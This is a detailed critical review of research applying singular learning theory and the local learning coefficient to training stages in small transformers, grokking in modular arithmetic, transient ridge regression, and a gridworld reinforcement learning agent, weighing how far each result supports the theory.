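Elliott and colleagues found opposing staircases in a different system, an agent trained by reward to reach a goal on a grid. At first the agent moved up or left with equal probability. Later it headed for the top-left region, passing through the goal where it could, and finally it went straight to the goal. At the transitions between these stages, its regret (the shortfall from the best possible reward) dropped quickly while the estimated LLC rose. This result extends the pattern seen under SGD, but the study did not repeat the sampling experiment.

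There is no proof of the opposing staircases even for deep linear networks, which are simpler and whose course of training is already known exactly for suitable starting weights. Levine listed this as an open problem in September 2026. The first task he sets is to find a version of the LLC that makes sense at a saddle.

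## What did the experiments on small transformers find?

Chen and colleagues could list many of the toy model's solutions before they trained it. Nobody can do that for a transformer, so Hoogland, Wang and colleagues started from measurements instead. In *The Developmental Landscape of In-Context Learning*, posted in February 2024, they estimated the LLC at many points during training, divided the run at the plateaus of the resulting curve, and then looked for changes in the network that matched the divisions. The journal version appeared in 2025 as *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers*.

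### The two networks

The first network is a language model with about 3 million parameters and two layers of attention heads. It lacks the other processing layers that commercial models place between attention layers. Hoogland and colleagues trained it for 50,000 steps to predict the next token in a subset of the Pile, a large collection of text. Two layers are enough for an induction head and the previous-token head it relies on.

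The second network has about 50,000 parameters and solves small regression problems. Each problem has a hidden vector t of four random numbers. The network reads a series of inputs x, also lists of four numbers, each followed by an answer y, which is t·x plus some noise. It has to predict each answer before reading it. Every problem has a new t, so the network has to work out t from the earlier pairs in the same problem and cannot memorise the answers. This is a simple form of in-context learning. The task is useful partly because statisticians know the best possible method for it. Training lasted 500,000 steps.

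### Dividing training at the plateaus

LLC estimates are noisy, so Hoogland and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to them with a Gaussian process. They then calculated the slope of this curve and placed a boundary between stages wherever the slope was zero.

The rule is simple at a peak or trough, where the slope changes sign. But the curve can also level off and then continue in the same direction without becoming completely flat. In these cases they treated the slope as zero if it was below a set tolerance, and they counted only the flattest point in each neighbourhood.

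Hoogland and colleagues measured the slope against the logarithm of the number of steps, because the LLC changes less per step later in training. This scale makes late plateaus harder to find. If the estimated LLC rises by 0.001 per step, its slope on the logarithmic scale is 1 at step 1,000 and 100 at step 100,000. The scale does not affect where a smooth curve peaks or bottoms out, but it can affect whether a flatter stretch counts as a plateau. They acknowledge that the stages depend on the scale, the tolerance, the amount of smoothing and the spacing of the measurements. Once they had fixed these settings, the procedure needed no further judgement.

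The next table gives the ten stages, five for the language model (LM) and five for the regression transformer (LR).

| Stage | Steps | Change in loss | Change in estimated LLC | Main change found in the network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LM1 | 0–900 | −2.33 | +26.4 | Learns which token tends to follow which |
| LM2 | 900–6,500 | −1.22 | +22.5 | Learns common sequences of three or four tokens; starts using word position |
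| LM3 | 6,500–8,500 | −0.18 | −1.57 | Previous-token heads start to form |
| LM4 | 8,500–17,000 | −0.40 | +8.62 | Induction heads form; in-context learning improves |
| LM5 | 17,000–50,000 | −0.34 | +1.77 | Nothing significant |
| LR1 | 0–1,000 | −0.32 | +21.4 | Learns to answer zero whatever the input |
| LR2 | 1,000–40,000 | −2.21 | +149 | Learns to use the earlier pairs |
| LR3 | 40,000–126,000 | −0.07 | −12.3 | Gets worse on unusually large inputs; many weights near the output shrink to zero |
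| LR4 | 126,000–320,000 | −0.05 | −44.1 | The shrinking spreads to earlier layers |
| LR5 | 320,000–500,000 | −0.029 | +3.56 | Nothing significant |

The LLC changes direction at four of the eight boundaries between stages. At the other four (LM1–LM2, LM4–LM5, LR1–LR2 and LR3–LR4), it moves in the same direction before and after, so these boundaries are more likely to depend on the tolerance.

### What changed in the language model

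The clearest match is at step 900, the boundary between LM1 and LM2. Hoogland and colleagues counted how often each token follows each other token in the training data and compared these frequencies with the model's predictions. The two were closest at this boundary. Until then, the model had been learning to predict from the current token alone, for example that "ll" often follows "te". Afterwards, its predictions moved away from these frequencies because it was using more of the text.

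A second measurement changed at the same step. Hoogland and colleagues set the positional embedding, the part of the network that represents where each token is in the text, to zero and recalculated the loss. This made almost no difference before step 900, but clearly raised the loss afterwards. A model needs positions to learn sequences of several tokens, and the model's performance on common sequences, such as the pieces of "Linux", improved greatly during LM2.

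The induction circuit developed over the next two stages. Two heads in the first layer began to act as previous-token heads during LM3, and two in the second layer began to act as induction heads during LM4. The loss late in a text also fell relative to the loss near its beginning, which is how Hoogland and colleagues measured in-context learning. On the opening of the first Harry Potter novel, for instance, the model became better at completing "Dursley" when the name had already appeared once.

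However, the circuit began to form well before the stage named after it. Near the start of LM2, the heads in the later layer began to read from the same directions in the network's internal vectors that the heads in the earlier layer wrote to. This was thousands of steps before their attention patterns became recognisable. The label "LM4: induction heads" therefore marks when the usual test could detect the heads.

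### What changed in the regression transformer

During LR1, the network learned to answer roughly zero every time. That is the best answer for a network that ignores the earlier pairs, because the hidden numbers average zero. The network then learned to use the pairs during LR2, when both loss and LLC changed far more than in any other stage.

The network's behaviour also changed within LR2. At first it got better at using the first few pairs but worse at using later ones. At about step 23,000, its gain from the later pairs levelled off, while its use of the first few kept improving. Hoogland and colleagues say that LR2, LR3 and LR4 might each contain smaller stages.

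In stages LR3 and LR4, the loss hardly changed. The network improved slightly on typical inputs but got worse on inputs much larger than those it usually saw in training. Many of the weights in its layer normalisation shrank towards zero. Layer normalisation rescales a list of internal values to a standard size, multiplies each value by a learned weight and adds a learned bias. If both the weight and the bias for one value become zero, the next layer receives nothing from it, so that layer's own weights for the value have no effect.

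This suggests why the LLC fell. Each weight that stops mattering lowers the LLC by 1/2 if the loss used to depend on it quadratically. The network's internal lists have 64 entries. If an entry that feeds 64 outputs stops mattering, so do 64 weights, and the LLC falls by 32. Hoogland and colleagues found similar simplifications in the network's embeddings and in some attention heads, which came to attend to the same positions whatever the input. All this happened without weight decay, a common training method that pushes weights towards zero.

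The researchers don't claim to have established this explanation. The argument requires weights that are exactly zero, and the measured weights were only close to zero. They also don't know how much of the fall these simplifications account for.

### Repeated runs and a smaller model

The first version of the paper reported one training run of the language model, and the journal version reports five, each with different starting weights and data order. Stages LM1 to LM4 appeared in all five. In three of them LM5 split into further stages, but the LLC estimates were too noisy late in training for Hoogland and colleagues to draw conclusions from this. The regression transformer also went through its five stages in each of five runs, with very little variation.

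The stages appeared in all five runs, so they are not accidents of one run. The repetition matters most for LM3, where the LLC fell by only 1.57, too little to be convincing in a single run. But all five runs used the same kind of network, the same data and the same measuring procedure, so an error in the procedure could have recurred in each.

As in the two-layer model, a one-layer language model's predictions were closest to the token-pair frequencies at step 900. It also started using positions then. But step 900 was the second boundary on its LLC curve, rather than the first as in the two-layer model. The estimated LLC had already fallen between steps 400 and 900, and Hoogland and colleagues did not investigate why.

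A fall in the LLC therefore isn't specific to previous-token heads. A February 2024 paper had suggested that the fall during LM3 might involve interaction between heads. The one-layer model has no second layer for an induction circuit, yet its LLC also fell shortly before a bump in the loss. Slightly different networks can also go through the same change in behaviour with different sequences of LLC changes.

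### The comparison with curvature

To check whether ordinary curvature reveals the same boundaries as the LLC, Hoogland and colleagues estimated the trace and largest eigenvalue of the Hessian throughout the regression transformer's training. The resulting curves showed only one of the four boundaries. Curvature and the LLC rose together early in LR2, but from about step 20,000 the curvature fell while the LLC kept rising. Both fell early in LR3, and at about step 120,000 the curvature began to rise again.

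This is good evidence that the estimated LLC was not merely tracking curvature, even though the estimator is sensitive to weakly curved directions. It is weaker evidence that the LLC detects stages better than the Hessian does, because saying that the Hessian missed the other three boundaries assumes that the LLC boundaries are in the right places. The curvature turned at about step 20,000, close to the change at step 23,000 in how the network used the later pairs, and there is no LLC boundary near that change. Someone who had started from the Hessian could have called it a stage and reported that the LLC missed it.

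The loss curve alone can also reveal some stage boundaries. It clearly shows the first two in the regression transformer, so the local learning coefficient (LLC) added the least information there. The LLC added more in the language model and late in regression training, where the loss curve shows little.

The February 2024 version also used a second detector, called essential dynamics. Hoogland and colleagues recorded the network's outputs on a fixed set of inputs, reduced them to three dimensions, and looked for sharp turns and similar features in the outputs' path during training. They found features near five of the eight boundaries, though some of the matches are loose. One feature was at step 2,500 and its boundary at 1,000, and another was at 106,000 and its boundary at 126,000. A sixth feature, at about step 169,000, matched no boundary, and they took it as a sign of a possible substage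 within LR4. The journal version uses only the LLC.

### How much do the matches show?

The study's main strength is that Hoogland and colleagues did not place the boundaries by hand to fit the other measurements. But they chose those measurements after seeing the boundaries. They tracked token frequencies, short sequences, use of position, several kinds of attention, cooperation between heads and performance late in a text, plus many more quantities in the regression network. With so many quantities, at least one would probably change during almost any long stretch of training. Mayo's objection to picking correlations out of a long list applies here.

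A stricter test would be to place boundaries at random, or at equal intervals on the logarithmic scale, and ask researchers who did not know how the boundaries were chosen to describe the resulting stages. If their descriptions were equally convincing, the matches would mean little. I expect the boundary at step 900 would pass this test, since two separate measurements changed there. The test would be harder for LM2 to pass, because three kinds of change overlap in it.

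Some of what the models learned in these stages was already known. Olsson and colleagues had described induction heads and found that simpler models rely on token pairs. *Stagewise Development in Neural Networks* traces the older study of stages in simple networks back to work by Baldi and Hornik in 1989. Hoogland and colleagues already knew roughly what a small language model learns, so they had a good idea of which measurements to try.

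The last stage of each network's training fits poorly with the claim that stages correspond to changes in structure. LM5 takes up two-thirds of the language model's training, and the loss falls by 0.34 during it, almost twice as much as in LM3. The model must have been learning something, but none of the measurements showed what. Hoogland and colleagues reasonably say that their list of changes may be incomplete. But if a stage without a matching change does not count against the link, the comparison can only support the theory.

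### The stages in which the LLC fell

The local learning coefficient fell during stages LM3, LR3 and LR4, while the loss was also falling. This is the most important result for the theory, because the leading terms of the free energy formula rule out both falling together.

The lower-order terms are unlikely to explain LR4 or LM3. With a million examples, a constant that explained LR4 would have to offset 50,000 from the fall in loss and 609 from the fall in LLC. If it came from a Gaussian prior of unit variance, the squared length of the weight vector would have to grow by about 101,000. That is about 2 for each of the network's 50,000 parameters, but many weights were shrinking during this stage. For LM3, the constant would have to be about 180,000.

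The problem could instead lie in the measurement. The estimator undercounts weakly curved directions, and weights that have almost stopped mattering would create many of them. The estimates in LR3 and LR4 may therefore have fallen further than the LLC did, or the LLC may not have fallen at all. Measuring away from a minimum is a weaker candidate, since that error would normally produce a rise. Random error is also a less likely explanation for LR4. When Hoogland and colleagues repeated the sampling, the regression estimates had a standard deviation of about 4.2, far less than the fall of 44.1. The rise of 3.56 in LR5, however, is smaller than that standard deviation.

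Hoogland and colleagues call a full account of the stages in which the LLC falls "an open problem". They note that lowering the LLC at constant loss would lower the free energy, so a preference for degeneracy might drive the simplification. But they add that an ideal Bayesian learner would not have been in the less degenerate region to begin with, and suggest that the difference may come from gradient-based training. That is plausible, but it relies on a difference between SGD and the theory to explain the result.

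The stages in which the LLC rises allow the same check as the toy model. The loss should fall by less per unit of LLC at each successive transition. In the language model, it falls by 0.088 per unit in LM1, 0.054 in LM2 and 0.046 in LM4, as predicted, but by 0.19 in LM5. LM5 would fit only if the LLC had risen by more than 7.3 instead of 1.77. Treating LM3 and LM4 as a single transition, since both belong to the induction circuit, gives 0.082, which is already higher than the LM2 figure. In the regression transformer, the ratio is almost the same in LR1 and LR2, about 0.015. The check is rough, because the late estimates are noisy and a stage may contain several transitions, but it gives the free energy formula little support.

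### The changing claim and its grade

The paper's title changed several times. *The Developmental Landscape of In-Context Learning* became *Loss landscape geometry reveals stagewise development of transformers* in a 2024 version by Wang, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues. That version stated that internal structure develops "in tandem with" changes in geometry and stressed the geometry's "crucial role". A later version was called *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, and the journal version replaced "Drives" with "and".

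The last change matters because "drives" is a causal claim. To support it, researchers would have to alter the degeneracy and show that development changed as a result, or rule out a common cause of both. The journal abstract claims only "suggestive evidence that degeneracy and development are linked", which fairly describes the results.

Before the experiments, the research agenda made the weak prediction that the learning coefficient could detect transitions in training. This prediction succeeded, since the local learning coefficient (LLC) changed while the induction heads formed.

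The antecedent hypothesis, also stated before these results, was riskier. If the constants are small and each stage counts as a transition, it implies that the LLC should rise in all ten stages. The LLC rose in seven and fell in three. The seven rises are weaker evidence for the hypothesis than they seem, because almost any measure of complexity would rise as an untrained network starts to learn.

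The descriptions of the individual stages were fitted to the curves afterwards. Nobody had published a list of the stages, or of their contents, before the curves were available. Barez and colleagues similarly call the wider evidence "largely retrospective", because researchers detect transitions and match them to known events after training, and have not yet shown that they can predict one before it occurs.

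### Measuring one attention head at a time

A plateau in the LLC is easier to interpret if the network is at a critical point of the loss, but during training it usually isn't. The February 2024 version didn't resolve this theoretical problem, but Hoogland and colleagues proposed as a working hypothesis that parts of the network might be at critical points for parts of the data.

George Wang, Jesse Hoogland and three co-authors refined the LLC in two ways in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, presented at the 2025 ICLR conference. They measured a single attention head by letting the sampler change only that head's weights. They measured a network's response to one kind of data, such as computer code, by calculating the loss on that data alone.

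They applied these measurements to a two-layer attention-only language model and compared how the curves for different heads developed. Heads with similar curves tended to have similar functions. The method separated induction heads and previous-token heads from a large group they called multigram heads, which handle memorised combinations of tokens. The tokens in a multigram need not be adjacent, as with an opening bracket and its closing bracket.

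The main discovery was a circuit in which multigram heads in the two layers work together. Refined LLCs provided evidence for this circuit, and the team supported the interpretation with other methods, such as disabling a head and observing how predictions change. This check is important because it does not rely on the LLC.

Recovering the induction heads was a calibration test, since their role was already known. The multigram circuit is a better result because researchers had not previously identified it. The theory inspired the measurement that revealed the circuit, but it did not predict the circuit itself. The free energy formula does not imply that a transformer will contain such a circuit, and the theory would also have been consistent with the heads working separately. Crediting the theory with more would require showing that simpler measurements of the same heads, such as the size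 of their weights, fail to reveal the circuit.

### Transformers that sort lists

In early 2025, Einar Urdshals and Jasmina Urdshals applied the developmental approach to another task, sorting lists of numbers. They trained one-layer attention-only transformers and studied how the attention heads divided the work. In one common arrangement, which they called vocabulary-splitting, each head handled a different range of numbers. In another, one head suppressed the copying of certain numbers. They regarded both as simpler than having several heads handle overlapping ranges.

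Vocabulary-splitting appeared with or without weight decay. As with the shrinking weights in the regression transformer, the network became simpler although nothing in the training method explicitly rewarded simplicity. The two cases make it less likely that late simplification is specific to one task, but they do not show whether degeneracy causes it, because SGD might tend towards simple solutions for reasons unrelated to the posterior.

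The pair also used their analysis of training to identify features of the data that influenced which arrangement the network ended up with. This result is closer to a useful forecast than a list of stages, because a researcher can change the data and see whether the arrangement changes.

### Larger language models

In February 2024, Hoogland and colleagues publicly conjectured that development would remain "macroscopically simple even for much larger models", but they did not say how many stages, or how much overlap between them, would count as too complicated.

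Timaeus later estimated the local learning coefficient (LLC) for models with billions of parameters, hundreds of times the size of the two-layer language model. Being able to calculate these estimates does not establish that their plateaus correspond to anything in the networks. Larger models also learn many more things at once, so gains in one part could hide plateaus in another.

The most informative published measurements beyond these small transformers concern compression rather than stages. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) studies Pythia, a family of openly available language models. It uses the minimum description length principle, which judges a model by the total number of bits needed to describe the model and then to describe the data using the model. For a regular model with d parameters, the number of bits needed to describe the parameters grows roughly like (d/2)·log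 n. The paper extends the principle to singular models and proves that the corresponding number of bits depends on the LLC.

Intuitively, a more degenerate network has more weight settings that are nearly equivalent, so its weights can be described less precisely without much harm. Researchers compressed the Pythia models by several methods, including quantization, which stores each weight with fewer bits, and factorization, which replaces a large matrix with a product of smaller ones. LLC estimates correlated closely, and in some cases linearly, with how far the models could be compressed.

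This is a derived prediction, since the theorem and the experiments were published together. It is also a stricter test than matching stages to events, because the quantity that the LLC should correlate with follows from the theory. The result supports using LLC estimates to compare the complexity of larger networks, though a correlation can be strong even if every estimate is wrong by the same factor.

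## Can the theory account for grokking and for abilities that appear and then fade?

In grokking, a network fits its training data early, does badly on new data for a long time, and then learns to generalise, often abruptly. A network can also do the reverse, first learning a general method and later dropping it for one that works only on its training tasks. Researchers had described both phenomena before anyone applied singular learning theory to them, so using the theory to explain why they occur accommodates known results rather than predicting them. Better evidence would come from testing further predictions, such as which of the two solutions has the higher LLC.

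### Why grokking is awkward for the free energy formula

In 2022, Alethea Power and colleagues reported grokking in small transformers trained on modular arithmetic. In modular addition, the network adds two numbers and gives the remainder after division by p. If p is 53, 30 + 40 gives 17. There are 53² = 2,809 possible pairs of numbers to add, and the network trains on only some of them. It can memorise those or learn a rule that also works for the rest.

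In *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* (2023), Joar Skalse denied that the theory explains why neural networks generalise, but wrote that he would not be surprised if it gave a good account of grokking.

The memorising solution and the rule both fit the training data almost perfectly. If the rule has the lower LLC, the leading terms of the free energy formula favour it at every n, so the posterior never concentrates on the memorising solution and these terms predict no transition from one to the other. Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* that the trade-off between loss and LLC does not cover transitions like this one, and suggest that lower-order terms might.

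Those terms would have to penalise the rule, but the most obvious one, a Gaussian prior, probably favours it. The prior penalises large weights, and *Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks* (Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel, 2023) cites a proposal by Varma and colleagues that the generalising solution needs smaller weights than the memorising one to produce equally strong outputs, but is slower to learn. If that is right, the prior makes a Bayesian learner even less likely to memorise first.

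Another problem is that n stays fixed during grokking, because the network trains repeatedly on the same examples. A critical number of examples therefore can't be used to predict when the change will occur. In *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026) use the LLC to determine which low-loss solution has the highest posterior probability, and treat the timing of the move as a separate question about the dynamics of SGD. This division is sensible, but it leaves unexplained the long delay that made grokking surprising. By contrast, Žunkovič and Ilievski (2022), in *Grokking phase transitions in learning local rules with gradient descent*, derive exact expressions for the probability of grokking and the distribution of grokking times, though only in two simple models.

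### Rules and lookup tables

The earliest LLC measurements on this task came from a hackathon in Melbourne in October 2023. Panickssery and Vaintrob (2023) trained small networks on modular addition for a range of primes p in *Investigating the Learning Coefficient of Modular Addition*. They defined the learning coefficient as an effective number of parameters, which is twice the λ used here, and calculated that the simplest network that can do the task would have a value of 4p. Their estimates grew in proportion to p but were close to 8p.

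For comparison, they trained the same kind of network on random tables, whose only regularity was that the order of the two inputs didn't matter, so the network had to memorise them. Its estimated coefficient grew roughly as p², and up to p = 25 it matched the number of memorised entries, 0.8p², apart from a constant offset. Ignoring the offset, a network with p = 23 would need about 184 effective parameters for the rule and 423 for the table. The fit worsened for larger tables, which Panickssery and Vaintrob attributed to their networks being too small.

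These are derived predictions, and they are useful because the estimates could easily have grown in some other way. The researchers' account of the factor of two is an accommodation. They suggested that the trained networks used at least two copies of the circuit that performs the addition. But the networks for p = 53 contained between four and seven such circuits, and the estimates for those networks differed by only about 10%. The researchers were surprised that the estimates depended so little on the number of circuits, and offered a tentative explanation afterwards.

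The comparison also involves two different tasks, so it shows that memorising a random table takes more effective parameters than learning a rule, but not that a single network's LLC falls when it groks. To study that, Panickssery and Vaintrob estimated the LLC during training. They restricted the sampler to directions perpendicular to the gradient, to keep it from moving towards lower loss, and called the resulting numbers ad hoc. The estimates correlated with the loss on unseen sums, although the calculation used only the training data.

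However, the LLC curve showed no clear sign of grokking in advance. A reader of Panickssery and Vaintrob's post pointed out that the test loss rose for the first five checkpoints and then dropped sharply, but that nothing in the LLC curve marked this point. The LLC estimate did begin to climb faster, but the falling training loss could explain that, since the estimates are too low away from a minimum.

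### Exact coefficients for a network that groks

Cullen and colleagues studied networks simple enough for exact calculation. Each hidden unit takes a weighted sum of the inputs and squares it, and each output is a weighted sum of these squares. With K hidden units, the network has 2pK weights going into the hidden layer and pK coming out.

Cullen and colleagues derived the LLC in two regimes. In the lazy regime, which they identify with memorising, the weights going into the hidden units barely move, so the network must fit the data by adjusting only the output weights. The loss is then quadratic in those weights, and the LLC is half the number of independent directions in which the loss changes. For modular addition, the LLC lies between p(2p − 1)/2 and pK/2.

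In the feature-learning regime, the incoming weights move enough for the hidden units to compute something new. Each unit has 3p weights, but multiplying the incoming ones by α and dividing the outgoing ones by α² leaves the function unchanged, so only 3p − 1 directions affect it. If there are no other redundancies and the network is not too wide, the LLC is K(3p − 1)/2. Cullen and colleagues identify this regime with generalisation.

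They describe grokking as a move from a higher LLC to a lower one, but their formulas give a lower LLC before grokking than after it. The next table shows the values these formulas give for the main experimental network, with p = 53 and K = 1,024.

| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| LLC when memorising, lower bound | 2,782.5 |
| LLC when memorising, upper bound | 27,136 |
| LLC when generalising | 80,896 |
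| Half of all parameters, the most any LLC could be | 81,408 |

The two LLC values are not directly comparable, because the memorising formula treats two-thirds of the weights as fixed. Letting those weights vary could raise the memorising solution's LLC, but hardly above the generalising value, which is already within 1% of the maximum. The claimed order would be right only if the trained network were much more degenerate than the formula assumes. Cullen and colleagues allow for this, and describe the formula's result as a reference value, which a trained network's LLC may fall below.

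The test of the formula checked only whether the final LLC estimate grows in proportion to p and to K. It did, so this derived prediction succeeded. But the total number of parameters, 3pK, grows in almost exactly the same way, so the test barely distinguishes the LLC from a parameter count.

Cullen and colleagues' result also seems to conflict with the earlier study. Panickssery and Vaintrob found that the estimate grew more slowly than network size and said that this was what one would expect of the true coefficient. Cullen and colleagues found that it grew in proportion to width and said that this agreed with their theory. Both could be right, since the architectures differ, but then the theory does not determine how width affects the coefficient until someone specifies which solution the network has found.

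### Did the LLC move before the network generalised?

The training curves are better evidence than the formulas that the network moves to a lower LLC. Cullen and colleagues averaged the curves over 100 runs with different random seeds. The network soon classified all its training examples correctly but did badly on unseen sums. The LLC estimate rose to a peak and then declined while accuracy on unseen sums climbed. The team found a similar relationship for other values of p, network width, learning rate and weight decay.

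The peak came before generalisation and the decline accompanied it, so only the peak could serve as a forecast. But one can't recognise a peak until the decline has begun. Cullen and colleagues did not try to forecast generalisation in a run whose outcome they didn't know. Averaging 100 runs may also hide runs in which the order was different.

The trace of the Hessian, an ordinary measure of curvature, also peaked before generalisation, so a warning based on the peak might work without the LLC. The trace and LLC curves stayed close until grokking was over, perhaps partly because of the sampler's settings. Cullen and colleagues used nβ = 30 and γ = 5, so a direction with curvature h contributes ½·30h/(30h + 5) to the estimate, by the formula for the effect of the pull. When h is small, this is about 3h, so the sum over many weakly curved directions is roughly three times the trace. A direction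 contributes close to the maximum of ½ only if its curvature is far above 1/6.

After grokking, the LLC estimate kept falling while the trace rose, which would happen if fewer directions mattered but those few became steeper. Cullen and colleagues interpret the result this way, and here the LLC does provide information that curvature alone does not. In other checks, they changed only γ and the step size, and the estimate for the same trained network varied by orders of magnitude, so they compare estimates only at fixed settings.

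Cullen and colleagues also measured how severe the grokking was by averaging the gap between training and validation accuracy over the whole run. A network that memorised the training data at once, got every unseen sum wrong for half the run and then got them all right would score 0.5. Runs that never reached 95% validation accuracy scored zero. Severity and the height of the LLC peak both fell as the learning rate rose. But a higher learning rate also moves the weights further at each step, which could shorten the delay by itself. Separating the two explanations would require varying the peak while holding the learning rate fixed. Cullen and colleagues call the link interpretive and do not claim to have derived it.

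The falling LLC is at best a derived prediction, and Panickssery and Vaintrob had already reported that the estimated LLC followed the test loss. The theory still does not predict when grokking will happen. In *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*, Lakkapragada asked how well the free energy could predict when a model will grok, but his experiment on the timing of transitions in toy models was inconclusive.

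### A general method that fades

Carroll and colleagues studied the opposite change, in a setting that suits the theory better. They trained transformers with about 2.65 million parameters on regression problems like those Hoogland and colleagues used, except that the hidden vector t has eight entries and comes from a fixed list of M vectors, called tasks. Every training step used 1,024 new sequences, so the number of examples did grow with the number of steps.

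A network can handle these problems in two ways. Ridge regression finds the vector that best fits the pairs of inputs and answers so far, with a penalty on large entries, and works for any task. The specialised method averages the M tasks on the list, weighting each by how well it fits the pairs so far. If three pairs are enough to rule out all but one task on the list, the specialised method recovers all eight entries of t, whereas ridge regression has only three equations for eight unknowns. But the specialised method does badly on a task that isn't on the list.

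Allan Raventós and colleagues showed in 2023 that trained networks end up close to the specialised method when M is small and to ridge regression when M is large. In 2024, Madhur Panwar and colleagues noticed that, for intermediate M, the loss on new tasks first falls and then rises, as if the network learned ridge regression and then moved away from it. Carroll and colleagues named this "transient ridge".

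They explain it by the trade-off between loss and LLC. For every finite M, the specialised method has the lower loss on the training tasks, but its advantage shrinks as M grows because a larger set of tasks more closely resembles the full range of possible tasks. Its LLC should also rise with M, since the network has more to memorise.

| Number of tasks | Specialised method compared with ridge | Expected course of training | Runs that took this course |
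|---|---|---|---|
| Low | much lower loss, lower LLC | straight to the specialised method | M = 1 to 4 |
| Intermediate | lower loss, higher LLC | towards ridge, then to the specialised method | M = 16 to 128 |
| High | slightly lower loss, much higher LLC | to ridge, with no change before training ends | M = 362 and above |

Runs with 6 or 8 tasks fell between the first two patterns, and runs with 182 or 256 fell between the last two. Raventós, Panwar and their colleagues had already reported the main pattern, so the last column shows only that the explanation fits a result that was already known. The new evidence concerns the LLC.

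### Testing the explanation

The explanation requires the specialised method's LLC to rise with M and to overtake that of ridge regression at about the point where transience begins. Carroll and colleagues estimated the LLC of each network at the end of training and found both. This derived prediction could have failed. If the specialised networks had still had the lower LLC at M = 64, the leading terms would not have explained why they approached ridge regression first.

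The predicted fall in the loss gap was a much easier test, because it follows from the definitions of the two methods. Carroll and colleagues also expected the change of direction to come later as M grew. The loss on new tasks was lowest at step 2,570 for M = 16, step 9,200 for M = 64 and step 14,700 for M = 128, and three smaller architectures showed a similar trend. But the researchers did not calculate a critical number of examples from their losses and LLCs, so any delay that increased with M would have fit the explanation.

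The LLC measurements have weaknesses too. The estimate for the specialised networks stopped rising above M = 32, which surprised Carroll and colleagues. They suggest that these networks may only partly implement the specialised method. The sampling also looked unfinished for the final networks with low M, which are some of the networks the comparison depends on. If their losses were still drifting upward, their LLC estimates were too low, exaggerating the rise with M.

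The estimates describe the loss landscape only at a coarse scale. With nβ = 30, every 30 units of estimated LLC correspond to an average rise of 1 in the loss, while noise in the answers accounts for a loss of only 0.125. Many of the sampled parameters therefore perform far worse than either method. The two LLCs might rank differently closer to the minimum, where the theory defines them.

### The runs that do not fit

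If the explanation is right, the LLC should rise as a network leaves ridge regression for the specialised method. Carroll and colleagues estimated the LLC throughout training. For some of the smaller intermediate values of M, it rose sharply at about the predicted time. For the larger ones, the rise was weaker or absent, even though these networks also changed methods. The change of method came close to, or during, a general fall in the LLC that also occurred in runs without transient ridge. The data don't show whether that fall hid the expected rise or the change didn't require one.

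The runs with many tasks are harder to reconcile with the theory. The specialised method has the lower loss for every finite M, so with enough data the posterior should always move to it. The networks with 362 or more tasks never did. Carroll and colleagues consider four reasons:

- **Capacity:** the network may be too small to implement the specialised method for so many tasks. In support of this, smaller architectures stopped specialising at slightly lower values of M.
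- **Too little training:** the change might come later. But for M = 256 the loss on new tasks was lowest at step 29,700 out of 150,000, so the limit does not seem to arise because the change is due just after training ends.
- **Lost flexibility:** the general fall in the LLC may reflect weights shrinking towards zero, which could make later changes difficult.
- **A real difference between SGD and Bayesian learning:** the posterior would move, but the optimiser does not.

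They reach no firm conclusion. The last two would limit how far the free energy formula applies to training, since a network could then stay indefinitely at a solution that the posterior would move away from.

Elliott and colleagues list this study among works that "predict and experimentally verify" stagewise learning, though they also call the connection with SGD conjectural. "Predict" is fair for the order of the two LLCs, which was a derived prediction. It does not fit transient ridge, which Panwar and colleagues had already reported, or the networks that stayed with ridge regression, because nobody had calculated how long they should stay with it.

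## Has the theory yielded predictions that were derived first and then tested?

Carroll and colleagues explained why ridge regression fades during training after other researchers had already reported that it does. Four later studies instead used the theory, or a quantity it defines, to predict something nobody had yet measured, and then tested the prediction experimentally. All four published the prediction and the result together, so most of their successes can count only as derived predictions. The reinforcement learning study is a partial exception, because it tests a rule that Chen and colleagues had published in 2023.

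### Replacing loss with regret

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns from rewards instead of correct answers. Its network defines a policy, which gives the probability of each action in each situation. Elliott and colleagues judged policies by their regret, the amount by which the average reward falls short of the best possible. Since a reward is not a probability, they needed a substitute for the posterior to apply the theory. They gave each parameter setting w a weight of φ(w)·exp(−n·Gₙ(w)), where Gₙ(w) estimates the regret of w from n episodes.

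Those episodes come from the agent's earlier policies, not from w, so the estimate needs a correction. If w is twice as likely as the earlier policy to choose the actions in an episode, the episode counts double. The environment's probabilities cancel out of this ratio, so the estimate doesn't require them.

Elliott and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, the free energy of a region is n·Gₙ(w*) + λ·log n plus smaller terms, where λ is the LLC of the regret. The main condition is that no possible episode has a higher return than the best policy's average return from the same starting position. This holds if the outcome of every action is certain and the network can represent an optimal policy. It fails in many games of chance, where a lucky episode can exceed that average. The paper acknowledges that Edmund Lau found an error in the original version of this condition.

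The formula again implies that the posterior should move from simple policies with high regret to complex policies with low regret. But it does not give a natural critical number of episodes, because that number depends on the unit of reward. Doubling every reward leaves the best policy unchanged but doubles the differences in regret, which roughly halves the critical number.

### The mouse and the cheese

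The test used a grid of 11 × 11 open cells containing a mouse (the agent) and a piece of cheese (the goal). Rewards shrink with time, so at a discount rate of 0.98, reaching the cheese on the tenth step earns 0.98⁹, or about 0.83. The mouse and cheese have only 14,520 possible arrangements, so the researchers could calculate the regret exactly. In the main runs, the cheese appeared in a random cell in 60% of episodes and in the top-left corner in the rest.

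The next table gives LLC estimates averaged over 25 runs. The regrets are approximate and were calculated for ideal versions of the three policies.

| Phase | What the mouse does | Regret | Mean LLC | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Moves up or left with equal probability | 0.51 | 28.4 | 5.7 |
| 2 | Heads for the top-left corner, through the cheese where possible | 0.37 | 126.2 | 47.0 |
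| 3 | Takes a shortest path to the cheese | 0 | 328.7 | 85.2 |

The LLC rose at both transitions, as predicted. Elliott and colleagues also tracked a much simpler measure, the length of the weight vector. It rose steadily, without steps, and stayed between 70 and 77, so growing weights alone do not explain the staircase.

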